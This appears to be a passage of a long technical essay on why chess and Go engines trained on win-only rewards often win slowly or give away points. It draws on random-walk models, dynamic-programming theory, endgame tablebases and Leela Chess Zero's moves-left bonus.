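The choices can change quickly during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found that in a typical agent learning Atari video games, the highest-valued action changed in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. They thought the most likely cause was high-variance updates to deep networks. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) examines how an update on one batch of data also changes the network's outputs for states outside that batch. If won chess positions behave similarly, two versions of a program saved a short time apart might settle many ties differently, which would be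 evidence against deeply fixed habits. But most of the agents Schaul and colleagues studied act on the highest value estimate, and the loop between search and prior in AlphaZero could make its choices more stable.

Varying errors fit the indifference argument. With such errors, the agent does not consistently favour long games, and a real advantage for the faster win would decide the choice if it were larger than the errors.

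A fixed habit is harder to reconcile with indifference. Suppose two moves win with equal certainty, but the slow one has a prior of 0.99 and the fast one 0.01. With 400 visits and an exploration constant of 1.5, the fast move would need a value advantage of about 0.15 to get as many visits as the slow one. A program that plays the most visited move would therefore keep choosing the slow win even if it were noticeably less certain. An indifferent program would let any small advantage decide the choice, and this one doesn't. If the program did the same wherever a slow win was available, it would have acquired, by accident, a stable preference for prolonging games, even when that made winning somewhat less certain.

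A habit of moving the rook may delay mate in one position and be the quickest way to mate in another, so it isn't a preference for longer games. To show that preference, an agent would have to favor slower moves across positions where those moves have little else in common. Separate accidents in separate positions are unlikely to produce that pattern. But the same network evaluates every position, so a single chance bias toward quiet moves might lengthen most of its won games.

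A second network trained from a different random start might just as easily tend towards quick attacks. Fixed habits are therefore consistent with the claim that slow wins can be explained without a reward for delay, but not with the stronger claim that the trained agent itself is indifferent.

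## Why would arbitrary choices lengthen a game, and can they lose the win?

Errors that vary from position to position make won games longer than necessary, even though they favour fast moves about as often as slow ones, because no error can produce a win faster than the shortest one available. Suppose an agent can win in 20 moves or in 200 and picks between them at random. Its wins average 110 moves, 90 more than it needed. Random choices would shorten games only for a player that had been choosing the slow wins more than half the time.

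Single moves work the same way. If White's fastest forced mate takes ten moves, it takes nine after White's best move and Black's best reply. A careless move that still wins can turn mate in ten into mate in thirty. A poor reply by Black can also bring mate closer, and a losing player with an undiscounted reward has no reason to avoid such replies. But Brausch's games were against Stockfish, which delays mate as long as it can once its search finds one.

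Moves that bring mate closer may also be scarce. In a position with 25 winning moves, 3 might bring mate closer, 14 leave it as far off as before and 8 push it further away. An agent that chooses among them without regard to speed would move closer to mate 12% of the time and further from it 32% of the time. On average, its moves would take it away from mate even though it has no preference for long games.

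### The distance to mate as a random walk

A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. Let d be the number of moves in which the winner could force mate with best play. On each turn, suppose that d falls by one with probability p, rises by one with probability q and otherwise stays the same, and that d has no upper limit. Let m be the average number of moves it takes to bring d down by one. The agent always spends one move. With probability 1 − p − q it is then back where it started and needs another m moves on average. With probability q it has two steps to make up, which takes 2m. So

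m = 1 + (1 − p − q)m + 2qm

and therefore m = 1/(p − q), as long as p is larger than q. Bringing d down to zero takes d/(p − q) moves on average. For a win that needs ten moves, the model gives:

| p (progress) | q (lost ground) | Average length | Games finished within 50 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | all |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | nearly all |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 50 | about 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 200 | about 13% |

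The long games come mainly from agents undoing their own progress. The agent in the second row wastes half its moves but needs only 20. With p at 0.3, the average would be 33 moves instead of 200 if the agent never undid its progress.

In the last row, half of the games end within about 130 moves, while about 12% last more than 400. People are more likely to post a 400-move game on a forum than a 130-move one, so the famous examples are probably slower than a typical win.

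If q equals p, the agent still reaches mate eventually, but the average number of moves is infinite. If q is larger than p, it may never reach mate. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.3, the chance of ever reaching mate from ten moves away is (p/q)^10, or about 16%. Chess has a finite number of won positions, so the distance does have a maximum. With a maximum of 30 moves, the same walk is certain to reach mate but takes about 24,000 moves on average. The maximum makes almost no difference to the last row of the table, where the average drops from 200 to 198.

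Real play is less regular than this. The probabilities change from one position to the next, and a single bad move can add more than one to the distance. A searching program also tends to find a mate once it is close. If the agent in the last row always finished directly from three moves away, its average would fall to 143, and its games would consist of a long period of wandering and then an abrupt finish. We can't conclude from this model that Leela plays like this, but it shows that an agent could turn a 10-move win into a 200-move one without preferring long games, even while making progress slightly more often than it lost ground.

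### Keeping a win and collecting it

An agent that chooses arbitrarily among tied moves may never win, unlike the wandering agent described so far. In a game with one decision, repeated every turn, the agent can either finish or wait. Finishing earns 1 and ends the game, while waiting earns 0 and changes nothing. Waiting once and then playing optimally also earns 1, so the two choices are tied. But an agent that waits every turn earns 0, the worst possible result, even though each wait is optimal on its own.

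Whether the agent ever wins can depend on how it breaks the tie. An agent that always picks the first move on its list will wait forever if "wait" comes first. An agent that finishes with some fixed probability f on each turn wins with certainty, because the chance that it is still waiting after n turns is (1 − f)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With f at 0.01, it takes 100 turns on average and has less than a 1% chance of still waiting after 500. But if the probability falls too quickly from turn to turn, the agent may never finish. For example, if it finishes with probability 1/4 on the first turn, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, it has a 50% chance of waiting forever.

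If an agent's errors vary from turn to turn, it will win sooner or later, as it would with the coin flips. But an agent with a fixed habit of waiting will never win unless the position, or its information about the position, changes.

Mathematicians worked out the general theory decades ago. The finish-or-wait game is a problem in what David Blackwell called positive dynamic programming, which *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024), a critique of his work, defines as maximizing a total of rewards that are never negative, with a discount factor of 1. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, set out the main results with short proofs. They rest on the optimality equation, which requires the value of a state to equal the best available sum of immediate reward and expected value afterwards:

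V(s) = max over actions a of [reward for a + expected V of the next state]

By Blackwell's theorem, a policy is optimal if and only if its own return satisfies this equation. "Always finish" satisfies it because its return is 1, which is the larger of 1 (finish) and 0 + 1 (wait, then finish). "Always wait" does not, because its return is 0, while the larger of 1 (finish) and 0 + 0 (wait, then keep waiting) is 1. In this test, the value of waiting depends on what the agent will actually do afterwards. Finishing and waiting tie only if one assumes best play from the next turn on.

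If a policy passes the test, following another policy for one turn and then switching back can't increase the return. Repeating the argument shows the same for any number of turns, n. The original policy's return after the switch back can't be negative, so its full return is at least as large as anything another policy could collect in n turns. Letting n grow without limit proves that no other policy has a higher full return.

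Strauch also proved a companion theorem for problems with costs instead of rewards: an agent is optimal if its action on every turn satisfies the optimality equation. The theorem applies to the finish-or-wait game if each turn costs 1. Finishing then costs 1 and waiting costs at least 2, so an agent that always takes the lower-cost option can't get stuck waiting.

Ross shows that the same method fails with rewards, using an example from Strauch. In state i, the agent can stop and collect 1 − 1/i, which is 0.90 in state 10 and 0.99 in state 100, or move on to state i + 1 without a reward. Every state has a value of 1, because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough. Stopping therefore always gives up some value, while moving on gives up none, so an agent that follows the optimality equation moves on forever and earns nothing. No optimal policy exists, because wherever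 the agent stops, it could have earned slightly more by stopping later.

Leela's sacrifices in 2018 were a finite version of this trade. It gave up pieces to raise its estimated chance of winning from 99% to 100%, and then had a harder win to finish. A chess program can't keep making such improvements indefinitely, but the example shows that even a sensible preference for a slightly surer win can postpone the win forever.

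The recipe works with rewards if it also requires the expected value of the agent's state after n turns to shrink to zero as n grows. If the agent always waits, that value stays at 1. If it finishes with probability f each turn, the value is (1 − f)^n, because no reward remains once the game is over. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) splits optimal play into the same two requirements. A policy must be "thrifty", meaning it never gives up value, and "equalizing", meaning roughly that it leaves no value uncollected in the long run. An agent that keeps its win without ever finishing the game is thrifty but not equalizing.

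None of this requires randomness or memory. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, cites another theorem of Blackwell's: if a problem of this type has an optimal policy and its states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then it has an optimal policy that always acts the same way in the same state. "Always finish" is such a policy. An agent that doesn't know which of the tied moves finishes the game can still win by choosing among them at random.

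Brožek (2011), in *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games*, considered games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The defender plays optimally if and only if every move it might make preserves the value. That isn't enough for the attacker, because moving back and forth forever can preserve the value at every step without ever reaching the target, and the defender then wins a game the attacker could have won.

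A won position can offer many ways of waiting, including moves that don't look like waiting. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) studies problems in which one agent faces chance events instead of an opponent. It defines an end component as a set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty. All of these states have the same best probability of reaching the goal, because the agent can always go from the worst of them to the best first. For example, the corridors of a maze without traps form an end component, so a robot can move around them for hours without changing its best probability of reaching the goal.

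A search can ignore this wandering. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) merges each largest end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that can lead out of it. In the finish-or-wait game, finishing is then the only move.

### Ranks and tablebases

To finish reliably, an agent needs a measure of progress as well as knowledge of which positions are won. The theory of reachability games, in which a player wins by reaching a target, provides such a measure, called rank. Fu, Tanner and colleagues (2012) used the theory in *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* to plan the actions of robots in hostile surroundings. The computation of rank starts with the positions in which the agent has already won. Each round adds every position where the agent is to move and can enter the set, and every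 position where the opponent is to move and must enter it. When there are no more positions to add, the set is the whole winning region, called the attractor. A position's rank is the round in which it was added.

Fu and colleagues then compare two strategies. The first chooses any move that stays in the winning region. They point out that this keeps the win available but "does not necessarily guide it into winning". The second always lowers the rank, and from rank k it wins in at most k rounds. They also prove that none of the agent's own moves can lower the rank by more than one step, so the agent cannot win in fewer than k rounds against best play. A poor reply by the opponent can lower the rank further, but no reply can stop it from falling each round. *Strategy Iteration using Non-Deterministic Strategies for Solving Parity Games* (2008) notes that play also cannot cycle if the rank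 falls on every move.

Programmers build chess tablebases in the same way, starting from every checkmate with a given set of pieces and working backwards. A position's rank is its distance to mate in half-moves. A table that stores only win, draw or loss records which positions are in the winning region but not their ranks. An engine that relies on such a table can preserve the win with every move and still never deliver mate, like the agent that waits.

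Storage is one reason to leave out the distance to mate. The seven-piece tables that include it take up about 140 terabytes. The Syzygy tables, which many engines use, need 18.4 terabytes for the same number of pieces. They store the result and the distance to zeroing, which is the number of moves until the next capture or pawn move. Either of these resets the fifty-move count.

Following this measure does lead to mate, because players can't undo captures or pawn moves and a game can contain only a limited number of them. But it isn't always the quickest way. In one textbook position, White can take a rook immediately, which looks best by this measure and leads to mate on the third move, but a queen check would lead to mate on the second. An agent can therefore make steady progress by this measure and still take more moves than it needs to win.

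Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the project's list of settings, includes SyzygyFastPlay, an option that restricts the engine to winning moves with the shortest distance to zeroing. It is off by default. Without it, the engine uses the Syzygy tables to identify the winning moves, then chooses among them with its network and search, including their tie-breakers.

### Deadlines

Chess doesn't allow a player to wait forever, so suppose the finish-or-wait game ends in a draw after N turns. On the last turn, finishing earns 1 and waiting earns 0, so finishing is better. On every earlier turn, the two choices are tied, because an agent that waits can still finish later. An agent that plays perfectly always wins this game, but it may wait until the last turn to finish because it earns no more by finishing earlier.

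With king and rook against king, mate never needs more than sixteen moves, so a perfect player could waste 34 moves after the last capture and still mate before the fifty-move rule applied. Leela took 49 moves in that ending, close to the latest possible finish. To play this way, an indifferent agent only needs to judge accurately how many moves the win takes and how many are left before the rule applies.

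Without that knowledge, the agent can miss the deadline and draw a won game. If an ending has no pawns and nothing left to capture, the last column of the random-walk table gives the chance of mating in time, and the agent that averages 200 moves would draw 87% of its won games. Leela's play in Brausch's rook ending became purposeful near the limit, so constant probabilities describe that stage poorly, though one game is weak evidence that its play usually changes in time. An endgame table that ignores the move count can also list a position as won after the win has gone, for example when mate takes twelve moves and only ten remain before a draw.

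Limits on game length also favor faster agents among those that all win eventually. In the finish-or-wait game, an agent that finishes with probability 0.1 on each turn and one that finishes with probability 0.01 are both certain to win given unlimited time. Within 100 turns, the first wins more than 99.9% of its games and the second about 63%. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (2019) uses comparisons like this to rank strategies. One strategy overtakes another if it has the higher chance of reaching the target within t steps for every sufficiently large t. By this standard the faster agent is better, even with no discount.

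The size of the difference depends on how high the turn limit is. With a limit of 1,000 turns, the slower agent fails only about once in 23,000 games. A cap on the length of training games, like AlphaZero's, therefore gives an agent a strong reason to hurry only if its games often come near the cap.

One participant in the discussion of Brausch's June game proposed that when Leela was winning easily, it should treat the fifty-move rule as a 25-move rule and lengthen the limit again only if it found no win. This should break the tie sooner, but the engine could misjudge positions where the shorter limit mattered. The same participant recalled that Houdini, an older engine, had a similar setting and could lose suddenly when people used it in games. Another participant suggested training with stricter limits like those in makruk, a Thai relative of chess, where the count depends on which pieces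 are left.

### The risk in every extra move

Even when no deadline is near, a fallible agent takes a risk with every move it adds. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance on each move of spoiling a won game. It then fails to win about 1% of the won games that take 10 more moves to finish, 5% of those that take 50 and 18% of those that take 200. Shorter routes to a win therefore have a higher expected reward than longer ones. For the wandering agent that averages 200 moves, the loss is about 17%, slightly less than for a fixed 200 moves, because its many shorter games reduce the loss more than its few very long ones increase it. An agent that gave up so many points would be a poor chess player, and training would probably correct this.

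A chess program from Google DeepMind had this problem. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the winning percentages that Stockfish 16 assigned to moves in positions from ten million human games. The program plays the move with the highest predicted percentage, without searching ahead. The researchers labeled every forced mate 100%, however many moves it took.

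In one game against a human, the smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' programs could have forced mate in three with a knight check but chose another that led to mate in five. It has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any. They report that it sometimes fails to win from overwhelming positions and may draw or even lose, because small chances of a mistake accumulate in longer games. It also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. They patched both faults by hand. They assign a winning percentage of 50% to any move that would complete a threefold repetition. If the five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

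The largest program was rated 2895 against people on the website Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest three possible explanations: people resign lost games while programs make it finish them, the pools of players differ, and programs punish its occasional tactical errors more severely. They don't establish how much each contributes or report how often the program's indecision lost it points. But because the program learned from labels rather than from rewards for winning, it could not have learned that longer games brought more reward, and ties in its predictions were enough to delay its wins.

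Leela and AlphaZero learn from results, so losing won games should teach them to hurry, though how strongly depends on how many games it takes to measure the difference. If one agent mates in 10 moves and wins 99% of the time, and another wanders and wins 83%, about 25 games with each would be enough to tell which is better. But training usually adjusts individual moves rather than comparing whole styles of play, and one wasted move lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1 of a percentage point. If one move wins 95.0% of the time and another 94.9%, it takes around 380,000 games after each to measure the difference with reasonable confidence.

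This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a network doesn't learn about each position separately. It could learn general lessons from many thousands of different games, such as that a win is safer when the losing king is trapped at the edge of the board than when it is in the middle. AlphaZero's 44 million training games gave it many chances to learn such lessons. So training on results does encourage faster wins wherever delay regularly turns wins into draws or losses.

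The pressure to finish quickly fades as the agent improves. A beginner that spoils a win on 2% of its moves fails to win 18% of the time when finishing takes 10 moves and 64% of the time when it takes 50, so it has a strong reason to finish quickly. Once the risk has fallen to one in 100,000 per move, 200 extra moves lower its chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points. The risk falls to that level sooner in easy positions than in delicate ones. If slow wins come from indifference, they should therefore be most common in the positions that are easiest to win and rarest where delay is dangerous.

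The indifference explanation faces a difficulty. If a program learned to finish quickly while it was weak, because delay risked losing the win, it should still finish quickly once it is strong, since habits tend to persist after the pressure is gone. Part of the answer may be that the weak program learned to finish safely, which is slightly different from finishing quickly. Training on results rewards a lower total risk, and the quickest win isn't always the safest.

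A gambling problem in Ross shows how far this can go. A gambler with 10 dollars wants to reach 20 before going broke, and nothing else counts, so the objective has the same form as a win-or-lose reward. The gambler can bet everything at once or one dollar at a time:

| Chance of winning each bet | One bet of 10 dollars | One dollar at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
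| 0.4 | 40% | 2% |

With fair bets the two methods are tied, although the quick one takes a single bet and the slow one takes 100 on average. The quick method is far better when the odds are against the gambler, and the slow method is far better when they are favourable. Ross proves that with favourable odds no other way of betting does better than one dollar at a time, which then takes about 48 bets on average. A chess program with a large advantage resembles the gambler with favourable odds, at least if careful moves carry less risk than forcing ones. It may have learned as a beginner to protect its advantage and take small steps, and that habit would lengthen games even without any preference for length.

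If training gives an agent too little reason to win quickly, designers can add one. Leela now uses its prediction of the remaining moves to give shorter wins a bonus. Lc0's default settings cap this bonus at 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1 and apply it only when the position's estimated value is above 0.80. Even then, a large enough difference between moves in the estimated chance of winning outweighs the bonus.

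## What do game-playing systems show?

Indifference can explain a slow win only if the program's position stays winning throughout. A program that lost its winning positions and had to regain them would also need many moves, but the cause would be weak play. The best data on this come from Haque and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who compared Leela's moves with a tablebase in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They tested every position where a wrong move could change the result, more than 20 million in all.

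They tested two networks from the same training run. The strong one was the best the run had produced up to May 2021, and the weak one had received only 60 updates after starting from random play. Each network chose moves both directly from its policy output and after a search of 400 simulations. The table shows how many of those moves turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

| Ending | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 simulations |
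|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and queen against king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King and rook against king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King and pawn against king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| All six four-piece endings | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 47,581 | 714 |

When it used search, the strong network made about one mistake in 29,000 four-piece positions. Even the weak network, with search, never spoiled a win with a queen or rook against a bare king. In Brausch's May game, a slightly older version of Leela spent 49 moves on the rook ending. Its difficulty was probably in finishing the win rather than keeping it.

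The low error rate also suggests that a detour rarely spoils a win. If Leela made one mistake in every 29,000 moves throughout a game, 200 extra moves would spoil about 0.7% of its wins. This figure is rough because the error rate is averaged over every possible position, not over those Leela reaches in play. In queen against rook, the mistakes that remained after a search were all in positions far from mate.

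None of this measures how quickly an engine wins. Haque and colleagues counted a move as correct if it kept the result, and they tested each position separately instead of playing games out. An engine that moved its rook back and forth forever could get a perfect score. They had stored the distance to mate for every position, so they could have measured delay, but they left it to future work to find out how often Leela keeps a win while moving further from mate, and how often it would then run into the fifty-move rule.

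The group's later work doesn't answer this. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller added more endings, including samples of six five-piece endings, and compared Leela with Stockfish. They also counted only moves that changed the result, and they set the fifty-move count to zero in every position, so a move that merely used up the count couldn't count as a mistake. The slides for a later talk, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), list winning in the fewest moves as a possible measure, with the remark "Not used here".

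Sadmine and colleagues found that, without a search, Leela's network spoiled 1.14% of its wins with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, but only 0.23% with king and rook against king and rook. A large material advantage is therefore a poor guide to how safe a position is for the raw network. This complicates the prediction that slow wins should be most common in the easiest positions, because testing it would require a better measure of ease than material.

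The first Alberta study also shows how large the approximation errors can be. In one position, Leela's network gave a value of 0.91 to a king move that only draws (true value 0) and 0.85 to one that wins (true value 1). Leela needed about 12,000 simulations before it chose a winning move. The researchers picked this position because Leela got it wrong, so it isn't typical. But an error of this size would hide the small advantage that a very slight discount gives a faster win.

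### How often does Leela choose the fastest win?

A volunteer had already built a test of this. *Ender 62 Released* (Kappe, 2018) announced a Leela network trained only on endgames, and a user called evalon32 joined the discussion with results from a benchmark. The benchmark ran the engine on 1,000 positions from an ending and recorded how often it chose a move leading to the shortest mate and how often it chose any move that kept the win.

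To explain the difference, evalon32 described a position with 30 legal moves, one of which leads to mate in five. Another 27 win more slowly, and two allow a draw. A player choosing at random would keep the win 93% of the time but find the fastest mate only 3% of the time.

As the search grew from a single position towards 100,000, the chance of choosing the fastest mate fell and then rose. The same pattern appeared with two of Leela's general-purpose training runs, so it wasn't limited to the endgame networks. evalon32 didn't think it was a fluke and asked whether anyone could explain it.

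How Leela settles ties may explain the dip, though nobody in the discussion tested this. With almost no search, the policy output picks the move, and it may have learned some quick finishes from earlier searches. A moderate search gives more weight to small errors in the value estimates, which can favour a slower win. A very long search reaches checkmate, which favours the fast move. This explanation attributes the dip to noise, but a real bias in the value output towards long wins could also produce it, because a moderate search would give that bias more weight too.

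Up to a point, looking further ahead made Leela less likely to choose the fastest mate. This dip counts against the simplest claim about search depth, that Leela finishes slowly only because it doesn't look far enough ahead.

Leela is also very good at finding forced sequences when it has only one good move. Ruoss and colleagues tested it on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if Leela reproduced the full solution. With 400 simulations per move, it solved 99.6% of them. A puzzle normally has one right move at each step, so the values aren't tied. This network was newer than Brausch's, and most puzzles aren't simple endings, but we would expect this contrast if the trouble begins when many moves win.

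### A network with no games to win

Leela learned from millions of games against itself, and it's hard to rule out that it developed a habit of delay. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish avoids this problem. It never played a game during training and saw only single positions in shuffled order, so nothing in its training depended on how long a game lasted.

Stockfish does report the length of a forced mate, but labelling every such mate 100% threw that information away. The researchers' method also creates near-ties among positions without a forced mate. The network predicts which of 128 equal ranges, or bins, the winning percentage falls into, and the top bin starts at about 99.2%. Ruoss and colleagues convert Stockfish's scores with the formula

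winning percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

where c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of about 13 pawns is enough to reach the top bin, so a position with a huge material lead shares it with a mate in one. The researchers smooth the labels slightly, which preserves some differences within a bin, though none between forced mates.

The resulting program played at grandmaster level against people on Lichess, but when it was completely winning it sometimes switched plans instead of finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues describe its moves in such positions as somewhat random. On Lichess, however, the program sampled its moves only during the first five turns, to vary its openings, and then always played the move with the highest prediction. Its changes of plan must therefore have come from small differences in the estimates from one position to the next, the kind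 of error most consistent with indifference.

This is the clearest evidence that a strong program can delay its wins without having been rewarded for delay. However, the researchers illustrate the problem with one position and don't report how often it occurred or how many moves it added. They also didn't train a second network on labels that kept the distance to mate, which would have shown how much of the delay came from removing that information.

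The repair lets Stockfish choose among the network's five top-ranked moves. It shows that those moves already included ones good enough to finish the game. But because Stockfish makes the decision, the repair can't show whether the network itself would respond to a small reason to hurry.

The case also can't show what happens inside Leela. A network trained by self-play could have the same ties and also tend to delay.

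### Paying Leela a little for shorter wins

Leela Chess Zero's developers gave it a small incentive to finish games sooner by adding an output called the moves-left head, which the project announced in May 2020. This head uses the features the network has already computed for a position to estimate how many half-moves remain in the game. It is trained on finished self-play games, where the number of half-moves that followed each position is known.

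The developers hoped that the search would use this estimate to take shorter routes to a win, reducing what they called "shuffling". They also hoped to use it while generating training games, so that the network might learn to avoid shuffling and keep avoiding it with the bonus switched off.

Lc0's list of settings describes how the bonus works. The search compares the predicted game length after a move with the predicted length before it, multiplies the difference by a slope and caps the result. It then scales this according to how decided the position is. For the winning side,

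bonus = min(slope × half-moves saved, 0.03) × (1.65 × |Q| − 0.65 × Q²)

where Q is the estimated value on Leela's scale from −1 to 1. The expression in the second bracket equals 1 when the win is certain and is smaller otherwise. The bonus applies only when |Q| is above 0.80. A move that lengthens the game gets a penalty instead, and on the losing side the signs are reversed, so Leela also gets a bonus for holding out longer.

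The list gives the default slope as 0.00, which would cancel the bonus if it were exact. The slope is presumably a small number rounded to two decimal places. In that case it is below 0.005, and a move has to shorten the predicted game by more than six half-moves to earn the full 0.03.

A bonus of 0.03 is small, but it does more than break exact ties. It can offset a drop in the chance of winning of three percentage points if the only alternative to a win is a draw, or one and a half points if the alternative is a loss, because a win is worth 1 more than a draw and 2 more than a loss. Leela will therefore sometimes choose a slightly less certain win with a shorter predicted game.

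Richardson (2021), in *Lc0 Game Length*, wrote that the bonus tended to reduce Leela's "trolling" in endgames but didn't appear to add playing strength. Another user had said in June 2020 that it helped a great deal without fully solving the problem.

If these reports are right, the slower move's advantage in Leela's search must have been worth less than 0.03 in the positions where the bonus changed its move. That rules out a strong preference for prolonging games, at least in those positions, but not a weak one. A program that valued a longer win 0.01 more than a shorter one would also have switched.

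The bonus could also have overcome a fixed habit in the priors. With the exploration constant of 1.5 from Braun's program, an advantage of 0.03 offsets the gap between priors of 0.6 and 0.4 in a search of 400 visits, between 0.7 and 0.3 at 1,600 visits, and between almost any pair at 10,000. Leela's constant starts at 1.75 and rises during long searches, so Leela would need more visits for the same effect. But a small bonus can overcome a strong habit if the search is long enough, so the bonus's success doesn't show that there was no habit.

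Before 2020, Leela's search had no estimate of which win was shorter and no reason to choose the shorter one. The moves-left head supplied both. If an indifferent program had been given a bonus for speed but no way to estimate how many moves remained, it would have kept making aimless moves, so the bonus's failure would have been weak evidence against indifference.

The estimate reflects how long Leela's own training games lasted, not the distance to mate. If Leela usually took 60 moves to win from positions with a mate in ten, the head would learn to predict a long game there. The bonus steers Leela towards positions that it has tended to finish soon, which may not be the positions closest to mate. This might be one reason the bonus didn't remove all the shuffling.

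It is unclear how much these reports show, because they are users' impressions and the networks were changing at the same time. Training a network to predict game length can also alter the features that its other outputs use, so a network with the new head might play endings differently even without the bonus. In a *KataGo* discussion started by Smith (2021), one participant complained that the Leela project didn't have the metrics and experiments to determine whether the head had helped. A direct comparison would be easy to run, since anyone can set the maximum bonus to zero while keeping the same network.

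The bonus apparently did no harm, whereas earlier attempts to tidy up Leela's endings had gone worse. *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (123, 2020) is a discussion from two weeks before the moves-left head was announced. In it, Kappe said that Leela's endgame results were already quite good and that the games were "just ugly". He had once written a patch that gave small bonuses for things like extra material and pawn advances, and he called the resulting play semi-pleasing. glbchess64 recalled that previous efforts to make the endings look better had failed and made Leela less efficient.

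Others in the discussion doubted that the problem was only one of style. One user reported that an older Leela network solved 64 of 100 endgame puzzles, while Stockfish 11 solved 97. Kappe pointed out that much stronger networks had appeared since, but the result suggests that Leela may have won some games slowly because it had trouble finding the win.

If a bonus for speed leaves Leela's playing strength roughly unchanged, Leela probably wasn't losing many points by winning slowly. This fits the view that training gave it little incentive to win faster, but it would also fit a harmless preference for long games.

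### When a program hasn't learned to finish

When many of the training games of Braun's self-taught chess program were reaching the limit of 250 half-moves, Braun added two discounts to encourage faster finishes, and the program later recovered. This could easily be misread as an experiment on indifference, in which the program was slow because it had no reason to finish sooner and sped up because the discounts gave it one.

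The search discount of 0.99 per half-move is large compared with Leela's bonus. If its search reached both wins, the program would choose a 92% chance of winning over a certain win that took ten half-moves longer. The other discount applies in training, where Braun multiplies the result by 0.998 for every half-move still to be played. The network therefore learns a value of about 0.82 instead of 1 for a position 100 half-moves before a win, and about 0.67 for one 200 half-moves before.

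But Braun had left late positions out of the program's training data to stop very long endings from filling it up, and this omission makes the discounts look much less important. In the worst period, it excluded about one half-move in seven.

The estimated results of unfinished games then made the problem worse. Each estimate came from the program's previous search, which was often shallow, and became the training target for every position in the game, so a bad estimate at the end affected what the network learned about much earlier positions. Between 36% and 38% of the positions added to the training data had such a target. That is more than the share of games that hit the limit, presumably because long games contain more positions.

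Braun made other changes besides adding the discounts and restoring the late positions. He searched the late positions fully, ran a separate full search wherever a game was cut off, and changed the length-limit schedule and the resignation rules. He didn't test the changes one at a time, and he says it remains open whether either discount improves the final program.

The average training game in the final run lasted about 104 half-moves, far below the limit. This average is also weak evidence of how fast the program mates, because in training the program resigns most games that are clearly lost and starts many games from positions that earlier games had already reached.

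One of Braun's side experiments suggests that a program can judge a position well long before the game ends. He cut games off, searched the final position and then played the games on. When a continued game had a winner, the search had favoured the eventual winner more than 98% of the time. Finding mate is a separate skill, which Braun's earlier design had left almost untrained.

The missing endgame positions could explain the slow finishes by themselves, so the recovery is weak evidence for indifference. It would be a mistake to count it alongside the moves-left head as a second successful bonus. Indifference may still have made the finishes slower, because training does less to teach a program to finish early when doing so earns no extra reward.

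### Giving away points in Go

Go programs can similarly neglect the size of a win. Players score points by surrounding territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins, whether by half a point or by fifty. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors learned from a reward for winning alone. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, note that these programs give up points near the end of the game, and trace this to the reward, which is the same for every winning final position.

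Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero descends, also uses rules of thumb in its training games to avoid pointless moves at the end. For example, a player who would win by passing has no need to play on. The designers evidently didn't rely on the reward to teach the program when to stop.

Smith described "slack play" as the Go equivalent of Leela's trolling in chess and said that KataGo, a later and stronger program, doesn't have this problem. KataGo's objective combines the chance of winning with a smaller term based on the score, so a large win is worth somewhat more than a narrow one, but the objective still mainly rewards winning. Leela's moves-left bonus has a similar effect on speed.

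Pasqualini and colleagues went further and rewarded the score alone. They used 1.4 million self-play games to train a version of Leela Zero to maximize its margin on a 9×9 board. A new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of a 400-game match, so the researchers still selected for winning even though each network learned from the score.

The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. It won 48% of its games against a 3000-rated network from SAI, a related program that learns from wins and losses, and 15.5% against a 3500-rated one. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. Several times it had a clear advantage and failed to win. In balanced positions, it sometimes tried to increase its lead so aggressively that it lost.

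This was one training run, and the two programs differed in more than their rewards, so the score may not explain the whole gap in strength. But it lost the way one would expect a program rewarded for margin to lose. A heavy discount in chess has a similar effect. A small term for speed or score mostly affects the choice between wins, whereas a large one changes which risks the program takes.

The parallel gives some support to indifference, which explains both habits in the same way: the reward doesn't depend on the length of the game in chess or the margin of victory in Go. A preference for long games would explain slow wins in chess, but not why Go programs give away points. That would require a separate preference for narrow victories.

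However, a Go program that is ahead may give up points because a simpler position is safer, rather than because it is indifferent among wins. It would then be raising its chance of winning, like a chess program that picks a slower but surer win. Safety can be ruled out as a reason only when no remaining move could change the winner.

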